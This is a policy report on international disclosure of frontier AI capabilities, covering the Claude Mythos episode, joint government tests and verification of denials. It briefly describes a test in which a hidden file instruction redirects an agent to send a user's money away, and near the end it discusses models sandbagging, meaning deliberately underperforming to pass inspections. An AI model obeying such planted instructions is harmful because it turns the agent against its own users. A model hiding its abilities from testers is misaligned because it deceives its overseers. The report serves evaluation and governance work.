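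| The thresholds that trigger action | A way to judge how serious an alarm is | A clue whenever the sender visibly acts on one | The government, and companies that set their own thresholds |
| Summary results | A sense of how urgent repairs are | Proof that the skill is achievable, and an estimate of the gap | The developer, especially before release |
| Full results with elicitation methods | The means to test its own models equally hard | Ways to get more out of those models | The developer, the testers and the security agencies |
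| Specific flaws found | The chance to repair them | A way into any system whose owner has not repaired them | The finder and the software's maintainers; spy agencies may object |
| Access to the model | A search of its own software | A search of everyone else's, and a chance to distil the model | The developer, and the government if it controls exports |
| The weights | The same search, without depending on the sender | The whole capability, permanently and without safeguards | The developer and the government |

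The closest published equivalent concerns friendly countries. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) advises the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, on what to tell their counterparts in an international network. She would share testing standards and definitions of an AI incident by default. She places detailed test methods and forecasts of future capabilities in a "Gray Area". She would normally withhold access to unreleased models, their weights and pre-release test results, except perhaps from a few trusted allies.

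A state should presumably disclose less to a rival than to an ally. But the most useful thing to tell a rival may be the flaws that a model finds in other people's software, which Thurnherr's categories leave out. A flaw report stops being dangerous once users install the patch, whereas a rival that has learned a better way to draw out a model's skills can use it indefinitely.

Even the least revealing disclosures can give something away. In *Topics for track IIs*, a guide to unofficial talks, Guest and Williams (2024) warn that if some participants keep stressing AI-designed bioweapons, the others may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that models have improved in that area. News that a developer has started testing for a particular dangerous skill can have the same effect. Delegates could avoid this by going through the same list of risks at every meeting, whatever their own models have recently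 done. They could take the list from published documents. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* identifies common ground in more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries.

Thresholds reveal more when a government acts on them in public. If Washington has told Beijing that it would restrict any model able to take over a well-defended network, and then restricts one, Beijing can infer that the model has that ability. This suits a government that wants to give a warning without releasing test results, but it makes it harder to restrict a model without revealing why. Guest and Williams note that some responses, such as tighter security around a model's weights, are difficult to see from outside.

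### Research that rivals can share

Governments can also work together on safety research, which doesn't have to involve any particular model. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) identify four risks: the research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than the country sharing it, expose other national secrets or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols are less challenging areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations.

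Verification research looks for ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. It mostly confirms what a developer already knows, so it is unlikely to improve the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. But designing a check that runs on AI chips could require detailed knowledge of a rival's hardware. One side might also hide a backdoor in the system to fake compliance. To reduce that risk, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the system in public and paying people who find faults in it.

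Protocols are written procedures for tasks such as testing a model, reporting an incident or protecting weights. Bucknall and colleagues see little technical danger here, because the two sides would be writing down what both already know. They worry more about politics, because states and companies often use international standards to favour their own industries. Both countries have something to start from, as American developers have published safety frameworks and several leading Chinese developers have signed voluntary commitments released by a think tank under China's industry ministry.

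Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety research. The same computers could be used to train a harmful model, and a partner could tamper with them. Thurnherr, one of the paper's co-authors, would share evaluation infrastructure by default, which seems to conflict with this rating. But she means software such as Inspect, the British institute's testing platform, and the joint paper also treats such tools as posing little risk of exposing secrets.

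Evaluations are the most directly useful information to disclose in talks on misuse, but they would be among the hardest for rivals to share. Tests do not usually improve a model, but they can reveal elicitation methods or national security information, and joint testing may give visitors access to the models themselves. Bucknall and colleagues see less danger in collaborating on tests for false or biased content, or on making tests more reliable in general.

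These ratings come from expert reasoning, not from a record of past exchanges, and the paper deliberately leaves out how much good each kind of cooperation would do. This omission matters because the safest research to share would do little for a country that faces an attack next month. A common testing procedure, for example, wouldn't repair a hospital's software. Verification and protocols are good subjects for a technical group that meets every quarter, but an urgent warning has to include results or flaws.

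Bucknall and colleagues also describe an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets. Guest and Williams give a less encouraging example from AI. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it easier to control, but also makes it more useful, including to a hostile government.

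### Why tests for misuse are hard to share

*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) suggests that the United States and China exchange the best ways of red-teaming models for help with biological and chemical weapons. The goal is sensible, but a good test describes the harmful task, so it contains a lot of hazardous information, meaning true information that can cause harm when it spreads.

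To find out whether a model could help a terrorist produce a pathogen, testers have to ask about the steps at which an amateur would probably fail, and compare the model's answers with correct ones. Anyone who sees the questions and answer key can therefore learn which steps matter and how to get past them. A vaguer test would be safer to share, but testers would learn very little from it, because a model might pass by repeating a textbook.

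Cyber tests are easier in one respect, because testers can build an imaginary network with invented flaws. Nobody can use the solution to attack a real company, although attackers may learn general techniques from it. But a test that measures the danger to a real power grid has to resemble that grid. Bucknall and colleagues point out that such work may require in-depth knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure, which few governments would give a rival.

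Elicitation methods are sensitive even when they are shared without the test questions. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. The instruction was useful for testing, and some developers later built it into their products. A rival that learns how testers drew out a model's hacking skills can try the same method on its own models. The scoring system can also help someone who wants to build a dangerous model, because they can use it to check whether each new version is closer to that goal.

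Governments can still share a good deal about a test without sharing its contents, including what kinds of experts took part, how long the experts worked and how much help from a model the governments would consider serious. Early experiments also suggest that one side could run a test in a secure environment without seeing the test data. Singer's rule, that delegates may discuss how to organise a red team but not the prompts it uses, is about right. Under it, a recipient would learn how to set up its own test but would still have to find its own biologists to write the questions.

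### Claude Mythos, March to October 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos is the best recent example of different audiences learning different things about one model. The press made the first disclosure. According to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026), Fortune reported in March that Anthropic was testing the model and that it posed security risks, and shares in cybersecurity companies fell. The public therefore learned which risk to worry about, the lowest level of disclosure on the scale, before Anthropic had announced anything.

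Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) summarized the results for the public, reporting that Mythos Preview, the first version, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described a few specific flaws that maintainers had already repaired. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

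For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. The code does not reveal the contents, but once Anthropic publishes the document, readers can check that the two match. The company could therefore show later what it had known in April without helping attackers in the meantime.

Through Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive use, Anthropic gave a small group access to the model itself but did not offer them the weights. The programme began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. By 2 June, when Anthropic published *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. The company then added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many in power,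 water and healthcare. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, none of the members was Chinese.

China had already tried, at least informally, to get access. La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic* describes a meeting in Singapore in April, organised by the Carnegie Endowment, where a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff to let Beijing use Mythos. She made the request outside the formal sessions, and Anthropic refused. The request was unofficial, but American officials thought the Chinese government had almost certainly approved it, and it alarmed officials at the National Security Council.

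Chinese officials argued that they needed such models to find flaws in their own critical infrastructure. This is reasonable, but the same model could also search American software for flaws. Anthropic could have met the stated need while disclosing less, by running Mythos on software that China chose and reporting the flaws to its maintainers.

However, Beijing would have had good reason to refuse such an offer. According to former officials cited by La Nación, some American officials hoped that US intelligence agencies could use the new model to get into sensitive Chinese networks. China would be very unlikely to send the software behind those networks to an American company. American agencies would not want the company to help repair it either, because a state that warns another about a flaw can no longer use it for spying once it is fixed.

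Britain published test results. The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, had early access to Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up from earlier ones. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Mythos solved 73% of expert-level puzzles that require breaking into a system. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

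The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the results did not show whether Mythos could take over a well-defended company. A month later the institute tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. A foreign government can use these summary results to judge roughly how worried to be, but they contain no instructions for an attack.

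On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive cyber and biological requests. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards, but argued that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too.

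The order withdrew access, but it could not take back the published results. It also disclosed to foreign governments that US officials were alarmed, but not why, so those governments could not tell whether the model had shown a new skill or the officials had overreacted to an old one.

Washington soon relaxed the order. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department letter of 26 June let some partners use Mythos 5. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. By mid-July, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users. On 6 October Anthropic opened a programme for security professionals that has three levels of access and includes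 the newer Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's brief notice of the programme did not mention nationality.

### What Beijing could learn without asking

By early June 2026, a Chinese official could have learned from public sources alone what Mythos could do in simulated attacks, how quickly it was improving, some of the flaws it had found that had since been repaired, and which large companies were using it. Anthropic had also publicly forecast that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

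The official could also have estimated the gap between the two countries. La Nación reports that American officials had long put the US lead at about six months, but some now thought it had grown to between nine months and a year. Exame's *China teria solicitado uso de modelo mais avançado da Anthropic* (2026) reports that the consultancy IDC China also concluded that Mythos widened the gap. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists admired the model "to the point of despair".

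Public sources still did not settle how capable Mythos Preview was. Epoch AI set out to compile all the public evidence in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* because sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Some noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had launched without leading to a catastrophe. Neither Beijing nor most people in the United States could have settled the question without access to Mythos Preview.

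Beijing could not see the unrepaired flaws or learn whether American agencies were using Mythos against China. Chinese users of OpenBSD or Linux could install the same repairs as everyone else, so they benefited from Glasswing even though no Chinese organisation belonged to it. Software that only Chinese organisations use probably did not benefit.

An official American briefing on Mythos that contained only summary results would therefore have added little. Beijing was still anxious in August, when *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported private fears about a closed model that China could not use. A list of flaws in Chinese hospital software would have done more to calm those fears than another account of how powerful the model was.

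Washington can more easily learn about many Chinese models, because their developers publish the weights and anyone can test them. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation that found one of them, Kimi K2.5, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. Chinese companies have already made the most revealing disclosure on the scale without any agreement between governments. Beijing could fairly point this out when Americans ask for more openness, although Washington learns nothing from published weights about the models that Chinese companies or agencies keep to themselves.

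### The companies' consent

Most of what a government could disclose about frontier AI belongs to a company. Competitors can learn what is coming from pre-launch test results, and thieves may learn how to steal a developer's models from detailed reports of break-ins there. Training methods and weights are the most valuable secrets. Companies will not want their government to pass any of this to a country whose firms compete with them.

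Thurnherr writes that if a testing institute shares too much, companies could stop telling it anything the law does not require, and the institute might not know what else to ask for. Setting common standards would also become harder. The government would then have little to tell a rival beyond what the companies had already made public.

Anthropic worked with the US government and the British institute before it released Fable 5, and outside and internal testers together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. A developer that expected the results to reach the Chinese government would have reason to allow less testing. Anthropic would probably object to sharing them, since it says that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI.

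Consent can be easier to get after a model's release. Thurnherr moves test results to her grey area at that point, when competitors can try the model themselves. But a warning about misuse is most useful before release. Anthropic partly avoided this conflict in April by announcing Mythos without offering it to the public, which gave maintainers time to start repairs.

Companies also need their government's consent. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the June order an escalation in the use of export controls against foreign users of AI. Washington showed that it could, within hours, stop a developer from sharing a model abroad, but not that it could make an unwilling developer hand over results for a foreign government. Anthropic accepts that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through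 a transparent legal process, and it said the June order did not meet that standard.

Governments could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing with developers before the talks on what officials may disclose. Officials might share general test procedures and published thresholds freely, notify a company before sharing summary results, and get its written permission before sharing elicitation methods or access. Urgent flaws should be an exception, because they are in someone else's software and so aren't the AI developer's trade secrets, and the victims may not have time to wait for the developer's legal review.

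### Telling too much and telling too little

States may find it hard to recognise in time that they are disclosing too much. One warning sign during the talks is that the other side's questions shift from what a model can do to how its developers achieved it. Later, the rival's models may suddenly improve at the skill under discussion, or attackers may exploit a flaw before maintainers can repair it. Even these later signs prove little, because a rival might have made the same progress alone. Another warning sign is that companies become less willing to talk to their own government, though they may have other reasons.

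A government has a better chance of catching a dangerous detail before it discloses anything. It could give the draft disclosure to a few of its own hackers or biologists and ask whether it would help them do anything harmful more quickly. If it would, officials can remove the detail responsible and ask them to check the draft again.

Empty disclosure is easier to spot because it repeats what is already public or would be equally true of any developer at any time. If American delegates had announced in May 2026 that some of their country's models had strong cyber skills, they would have been right, but other governments would have learned nothing new. The British results were much more useful because they included the number of attempts and the fact that the simulated network had no defenders. A hospital could conclude from them that an unmonitored network was in danger, and that nobody had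 yet shown how much monitoring would help.

Officials will usually prefer to say too little, because revealing a secret can end a career and repeating public information rarely does. To counter this, the sender can ask recipients at the next meeting what they did with the last disclosure. They may not answer fully, but they should be able to mention a repair or a new test. If they repeatedly have nothing to mention, the sender should share something more specific or use the time for another subject.

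## Choosing who is told

A warning that helps one audience can harm another. Suppose testers at a government institute find that a new model can take over the software that runs thousands of water plants around the world. Their government could tell its allies, its main rival, every state through the United Nations, or the public. It could also tell them one after another, and the order would matter a good deal.

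The table compares the four audiences for this finding. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Audience | Speed | Risk of leaks | Value for defence | Who stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | Hours or days, if their agencies already exchange secrets | Moderate, and higher with each ally | High, because they can receive the details | Everyone outside the group, including most poor countries |
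| A single rival | Days, or much longer without a working channel | Few people know, but the rival may want to use the flaw | High for the rival's own plants, if it believes the warning | Third countries, and allies that hear later |
| All states through the UN | Weeks or months | Close to certain | Low for secret details, better for general advice | States with nobody to act on the advice |
| The public | Minutes | Total, by design | High once a repair exists, harmful before that | Anyone who has not installed the repair |

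Telling only the rival limits how many people know, but an ally that runs the same software would want to know why Beijing heard first. Only the software's maintainers can repair it, and they may not belong to any of the four audiences.

### The network of friendly institutes

Governments that trust one another already have a forum for comparing tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its new name in December 2025, when Britain also became the coordinator, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

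China is not a member, which MacCarthy and Schonander call unfortunate. Chinese testers can read what the network publishes, but they miss the working contacts that members make when they run a test together.

When the network started, its members promised to share research, domestic test results and technical tools "as appropriate", according to Thurnherr. That wording lets each member share very little. Most of what they have published since concerns methods. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first best-practice guide around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guide advises independent testers on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's best performance. In a separate paper, the Canadian institute favours openness about a test's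 purpose and method but would withhold dangerous datasets and techniques for bypassing safeguards.

States seem to keep their most sensitive findings to themselves. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the network's American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI models with weaker safeguards or none, and its agreements support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other American agencies can take part, but Edwards mentions no foreign ones. In February NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, said the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Members may well share results privately with close allies, but the promise they made in 2024 does not entitle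 any of them to information from the others.

### Three joint tests

The network published joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The United States helped lead the first but did not take part in the third. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later joint tests.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a test of safeguards in ten languages, which was part of the second exercise. In Kiswahili, models sometimes gave a disclaimer and then part of the harmful instructions.

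The third exercise moved from conversation to agents, which can carry out tasks with software tools. All the tools in the exercise were simulated. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that a safe agent should refuse, such as finding a fake passport. In other tasks, a harmless request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

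On the fraud and leakage tasks, the larger of two models behaved safely about 46% of the time on average, and the smaller one about 23%. The best scores for any type of risk were around 60–70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier conversation test. The two exercises used different models and tasks, and the later one ran only 156 tasks, once each per model and language. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that safeguards work less well when a model carries out tasks than when it holds a conversation.

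The exercise also checked whether AI models could do the marking. Two models disagreed with human markers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and language, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models were usually too lenient. One task told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the models classed it as harmless.

Other governments learned very little from this about what any particular company's model could do. Seah and colleagues write that capabilities were not the main focus, and they identify the models only by letters. The cybersecurity work used open-source models and existing benchmarks. Members could learn to test agents better without learning each other's secrets. A Chinese institute could probably have joined on the same terms, so the obstacle to inviting one is more political than technical.

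### What Britain and America should share

Thurnherr, whose 2025 proposal sorts information by how freely the British and American institutes should share it, gives three reasons for telling the network more. Common standards would spare companies contradictory demands and make it harder for them to move to the country with the weakest rules. Openness would also show that the governments hosting the leading developers take their responsibility seriously. Finally, other institutes could build on early research instead of repeating it.

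She worries most about leaks. Test results could point a criminal group or a rival laboratory to research it had overlooked, and a forecast of dangerous capabilities could give someone a reason to seek unauthorised access to a model. Sharing also takes staff time, and institutes that use the same methods may all miss the same things.

Under her procedure, an official first asks whether sharing the information would build trust, skills or agreement. If so, the official then asks whether it is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If neither is true, the whole network should receive it. Otherwise, only a few trusted allies might. Officials would decide uncertain cases individually.

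These questions suit a research programme better than an emergency. They cover the harm from a leak but not the harm from not telling an ally, and protecting an ally from attack is not one of the three reasons for sharing. The water plant finding would fail both questions, so Australia and Kenya might not be told about it while attackers could reach their plants.

Britain was bolder with Claude Mythos Preview, publishing its summary results while most people still could not use the model. This did no obvious harm. Thurnherr accepts that her categories need finer divisions. The level of detail probably matters more than the number of recipients.

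### The wider forums in late 2026

As of 4 December 2026, none of the wider forums is known to require governments to tell one another what their AI systems can do.

**The UN panel and Dialogue.** The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 researchers work from existing research, so they normally learn of a capability after someone has published it. The panel's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where every government had an equal seat. The panel can also publish briefs on fast-moving issues. But the Dialogue can't deliver an urgent warning because it meets only once a year, next in New York in May 2027.

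Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, proposes linking the institutes' network with the UN Scientific Panel on AI. This would bring testing expertise to more countries, but the institutes would be unlikely to share unpublished results. Doubts about the panel's independence could make them more reluctant. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* notes that three high-income governments and a private fund with roots in technology wealth pay for the panel.

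**The Security Council.** When the Council met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026, company executives made some of the clearest calls for disclosure. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for international reporting of serious safety incidents. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted stronger standards for disclosing them, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Neither proposal would necessarily cover a dangerous capability that had not yet caused an incident.

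China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said UN bodies should concentrate on sharing best practices, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The Security Council could in principle go further, as it did in 2004 when it obliged all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors and called on them to report the steps they had taken. But the United States and China could each veto a similar resolution on AI. The day before the meeting, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

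The summits on responsible military AI, which began in 2023, have produced non-binding statements. At the UN, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Such a ban would not necessarily require states to describe the systems they keep. The nearest existing duty comes from the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, whose members must check whether a new weapon is lawful, though they don't have to publish the result.

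Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil and Serbia among the signatories, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the organization's aims as promoting cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair. The article does not mention any exchange of test results.

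President Xi presents the organization as a response to the Global South. He also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). None of the founding members that these reports name belongs to the institutes' network, so the members of each group could easily end up warning only one another.

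MacCarthy and Schonander mention an idea, raised around the G7's June 2026 meeting, for a US-led coalition to shape AI rules. The idea is not known to include a duty to disclose capabilities. Such a coalition could exchange detailed findings quickly, but it would probably leave out China and most developing countries. The G20 includes both China and the United States, and Britain says AI will be central to its G20 presidency in 2027.

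### States that build no frontier models

Most countries depend on a foreign company or government to tell them what frontier models can do. Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's UN ambassador and a co-chair of the Global Dialogue, told UN News that the developers are concentrated in two countries, which "leaves other countries with a lot of questions" (*Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*). A bank in Nairobi or San Salvador may run the same software as one in New York, and criminals can attack either with the same model, but the Kenyan or Salvadoran government will probably hear of the danger later than the US government.

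American allies are not always told promptly. According to 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026), Australia, an ally and a member of the network, did not learn that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website until months later, from a message to a general e-mail address.

Membership of the network also brings limited influence. Kenyan staff wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third joint test, but Singapore ran them and decided how they were scored. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises, and conclude that a state can take part in tests without gaining authority over them. The documents can't show whether Kenya wanted a larger role, and Canada, a much richer country, has no recorded model runs either. But local control might matter, because the automated judges performed poorly in Kiswahili, and if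 the tests miss a danger in a country's language, nobody will be able to warn that country in time.

Wider disclosure can also help attackers. The UN has 193 member states, and some of them run hacking operations or tolerate criminals who do. If every government received the details of the water plant attack, at least one would probably use or leak them before the repair was ready. The poorest countries might then suffer most, because they often take longest to update their systems.

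This is a strong argument against sharing unfixed flaws and methods of attack. It is a much weaker argument against disclosing that a model has reached a certain level of skill, because that may attract some imitators but does not show anyone how to carry out an attack. A government that uses the argument to withhold everything is probably also protecting its lead.

Many of these states also need help to use a warning, because a ministry with nobody to install a repair gains little from hearing about it early. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) describes more than 1,500 written submissions to the Global Dialogue. Governments were the only group that put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

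### Telling in stages

Software engineers have long had to decide whom to tell about a dangerous flaw. The person who finds it usually tells the software's maker in private, allows time for a repair, often 90 days, and then publishes the details. A government could handle the water plant finding in a similar way:

1. It tells the software's makers and the few organisations that can help to repair it.
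2. Shortly before the repair is ready, it tells every state's computer emergency team which product to update and when, without describing the attack.
3. The makers release the repair, and the government publishes a summary of what the model did.
4. Technical details follow once most users have updated, unless they would teach a method that works elsewhere.

Project Glasswing roughly followed the first step. The second step would partly address the smaller states' complaint, since they would hear on the same day as the large ones. Attackers would also learn which product to examine, so the repair would have to follow soon after.

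Keeping rival governments out of the first step is difficult. In 2017 researchers told Intel about serious flaws in its processors. Before the news became public in January 2018, Intel had warned some large customers, reportedly including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, but not the US government. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, so anyone who warns a Chinese software maker can expect the government to find out almost at once.

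Staged disclosure also does little for people who are slow to update their software. Microsoft repaired a serious flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, attackers used the flaw to spread the WannaCry malware, which reached about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was repaired, and AI may help them do this faster. Poorer states would therefore need help installing repairs as well as equal notice.

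The comparison with software fails when there is no flaw to repair. If a model can write convincing fraud messages in Kiswahili, no update will protect the people who receive them. The time limit should then depend on how soon others will have similar models. In the meantime, the government could tell banks and police forces abroad what to expect. If a model can help someone make biological weapons, the government might tell only a few trusted governments and the companies that make DNA to order, which can screen for suspicious requests. The technical details might never be safe to publish.

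With Mythos, Anthropic mostly decided who heard first, and countries outside the programme had no say. Governments could instead publish a rule in advance. For instance, they could agree to first tell those who can repair the software, and set a maximum delay before telling every state. Developing countries would still rarely be first, but they would know the longest they might have to wait. Cryptographic hashes like those Anthropic published could later help them check whether the sender had kept to the limit.

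## Making a disclosure believable

A government that has chosen its message and its audience still needs the audience to believe the message. This is fairly easy when the government wants to show that it has a capability, because it can demonstrate it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out that the established way for a state to prove it has nuclear weapons is to detonate one.

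A state can prove that a model has a capability by demonstrating it, but it can't prove in the same way that it lacks one. To support a claim that none of its models can take over a power grid, China could let Americans watch a hundred of them fail at the task, but the Americans could still wonder about a model they hadn't seen. The tested models might also be capable of more than the tests showed. Unfortunately, the statements that would most reassure a rival are often denials, for example that a state has no secret AGI programme or that its models can't help anyone design a pathogen.

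### Cheap talk and costly signals

A statement is cheap talk if making it is no harder or riskier for the speaker when it is false than when it is true. Denials are usually cheap talk, since a minister can read out a false one as easily as a true one. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why rivals seldom settle their doubts by telling each other what they know. Each state has private information about its own strength and an incentive to misrepresent it. A weak state may boast, as Khrushchev did about his missiles, and a strong one may hide its capabilities to surprise an enemy. Fearon gives the example of the 1904 war between Japan and Russia, in which Japan's leaders rated their chances of winning higher than the Russians did. The Russians would have discounted a boast, and a full explanation would have revealed Japan's plans.

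A costly signal is an act that a state would not find worthwhile if its claim were false. A lying state must lose more from the act than an honest one. A lavish summit costs both the same, so hosting one doesn't show whether a state is honest. A better signal in talks on AI misuse is to report a software flaw that the state's own spies could have used. A government that planned to attack its rival's networks would lose a way in, while one that wanted to help would lose much less. The signal is still imperfect, because a state that knows fifty such flaws can easily give up one.

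In later work, Fearon distinguished costs that a state incurs immediately from costs that it incurs only if it breaks its word. For example, a president who promises on television to admit foreign testers by June will look dishonest if the testers never arrive. Such a promise is more believable only if somebody can punish the leader for breaking it. Americans may doubt that anyone in China can do that, and the Chinese have seen American presidents abandon their predecessors' agreements.

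Cheap talk can still be useful. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that it can convey more information when the two sides' interests match more closely. If Washington warns Beijing that a criminal group is using a model against hospitals in both countries, Washington has little reason to lie, and Beijing can act on the warning without much proof. Beijing will want evidence if Washington denies using the same model for spying, because Washington then has an obvious reason to lie.

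### What a denial or a test is worth

A denial does little to change the odds that a rival has a dangerous capability, as an example with this report's own illustrative figures shows. Suppose a government thinks it 50% likely that its rival has the capability, and the rival denies it. A state without the capability would always deny having it. A state with it would do so nine times in ten, since a few would rather boast or say nothing. Among 200 such rivals, half of them with the capability, 100 would deny it truthfully and 90 falsely. The denial therefore lowers the chance that the rival has the capability from 50% to 90 in 190, or 47%.

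A test works better if states that have the capability find it hard to pass. Each row of the table starts from a 50% suspicion that a state has the capability and assumes that a state without it always passes.

| Evidence | Share of holders who could produce it | Chance that the rival is a holder |
|---|---|---|
| A bare denial | 90% | 47% |
| A pass on a test that detects 60% of holders | 40% | 29% |
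| A pass on a test that detects 95% of holders | 5% | 5% |

The result also depends on how suspicious the government was before the test. If it was 90% sure, a pass on the better test would lower that only to 31%, and a pass on the weaker one only to 78%.

Several weak tests can add up to a strong one. If two tests each detect 60% of holders, a rival that passes both has a 14% chance of being a holder, provided the tests miss different holders. If both tests would miss the same hidden model, the second adds nothing. Two governments that can't agree on one intrusive inspection may therefore do nearly as well with several milder checks of different kinds.

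### How a dangerous model can pass

Nobody can fill in the table's middle column for a real AI test, because nobody knows how often such tests detect a dangerous model. A dangerous model can pass in at least five ways.

Testers may not try hard enough to find everything a model can do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list lack of time, lack of access and undiscovered elicitation methods as reasons a test may miss capabilities. A good test may require training the model further or examining its internal workings, and a government will be reluctant to let a rival's experts do either. Scher and Thiergart suspect that it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out everything a sufficiently advanced AI can do.

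A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer can arrange this to fool inspectors, or a model may do it unprompted. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two small teams from Britain's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to hide some of their ability. The other team had 160 hours of staff time to find those two. It identified one, missed the other and wrongly classified the remaining three models as sandbaggers.

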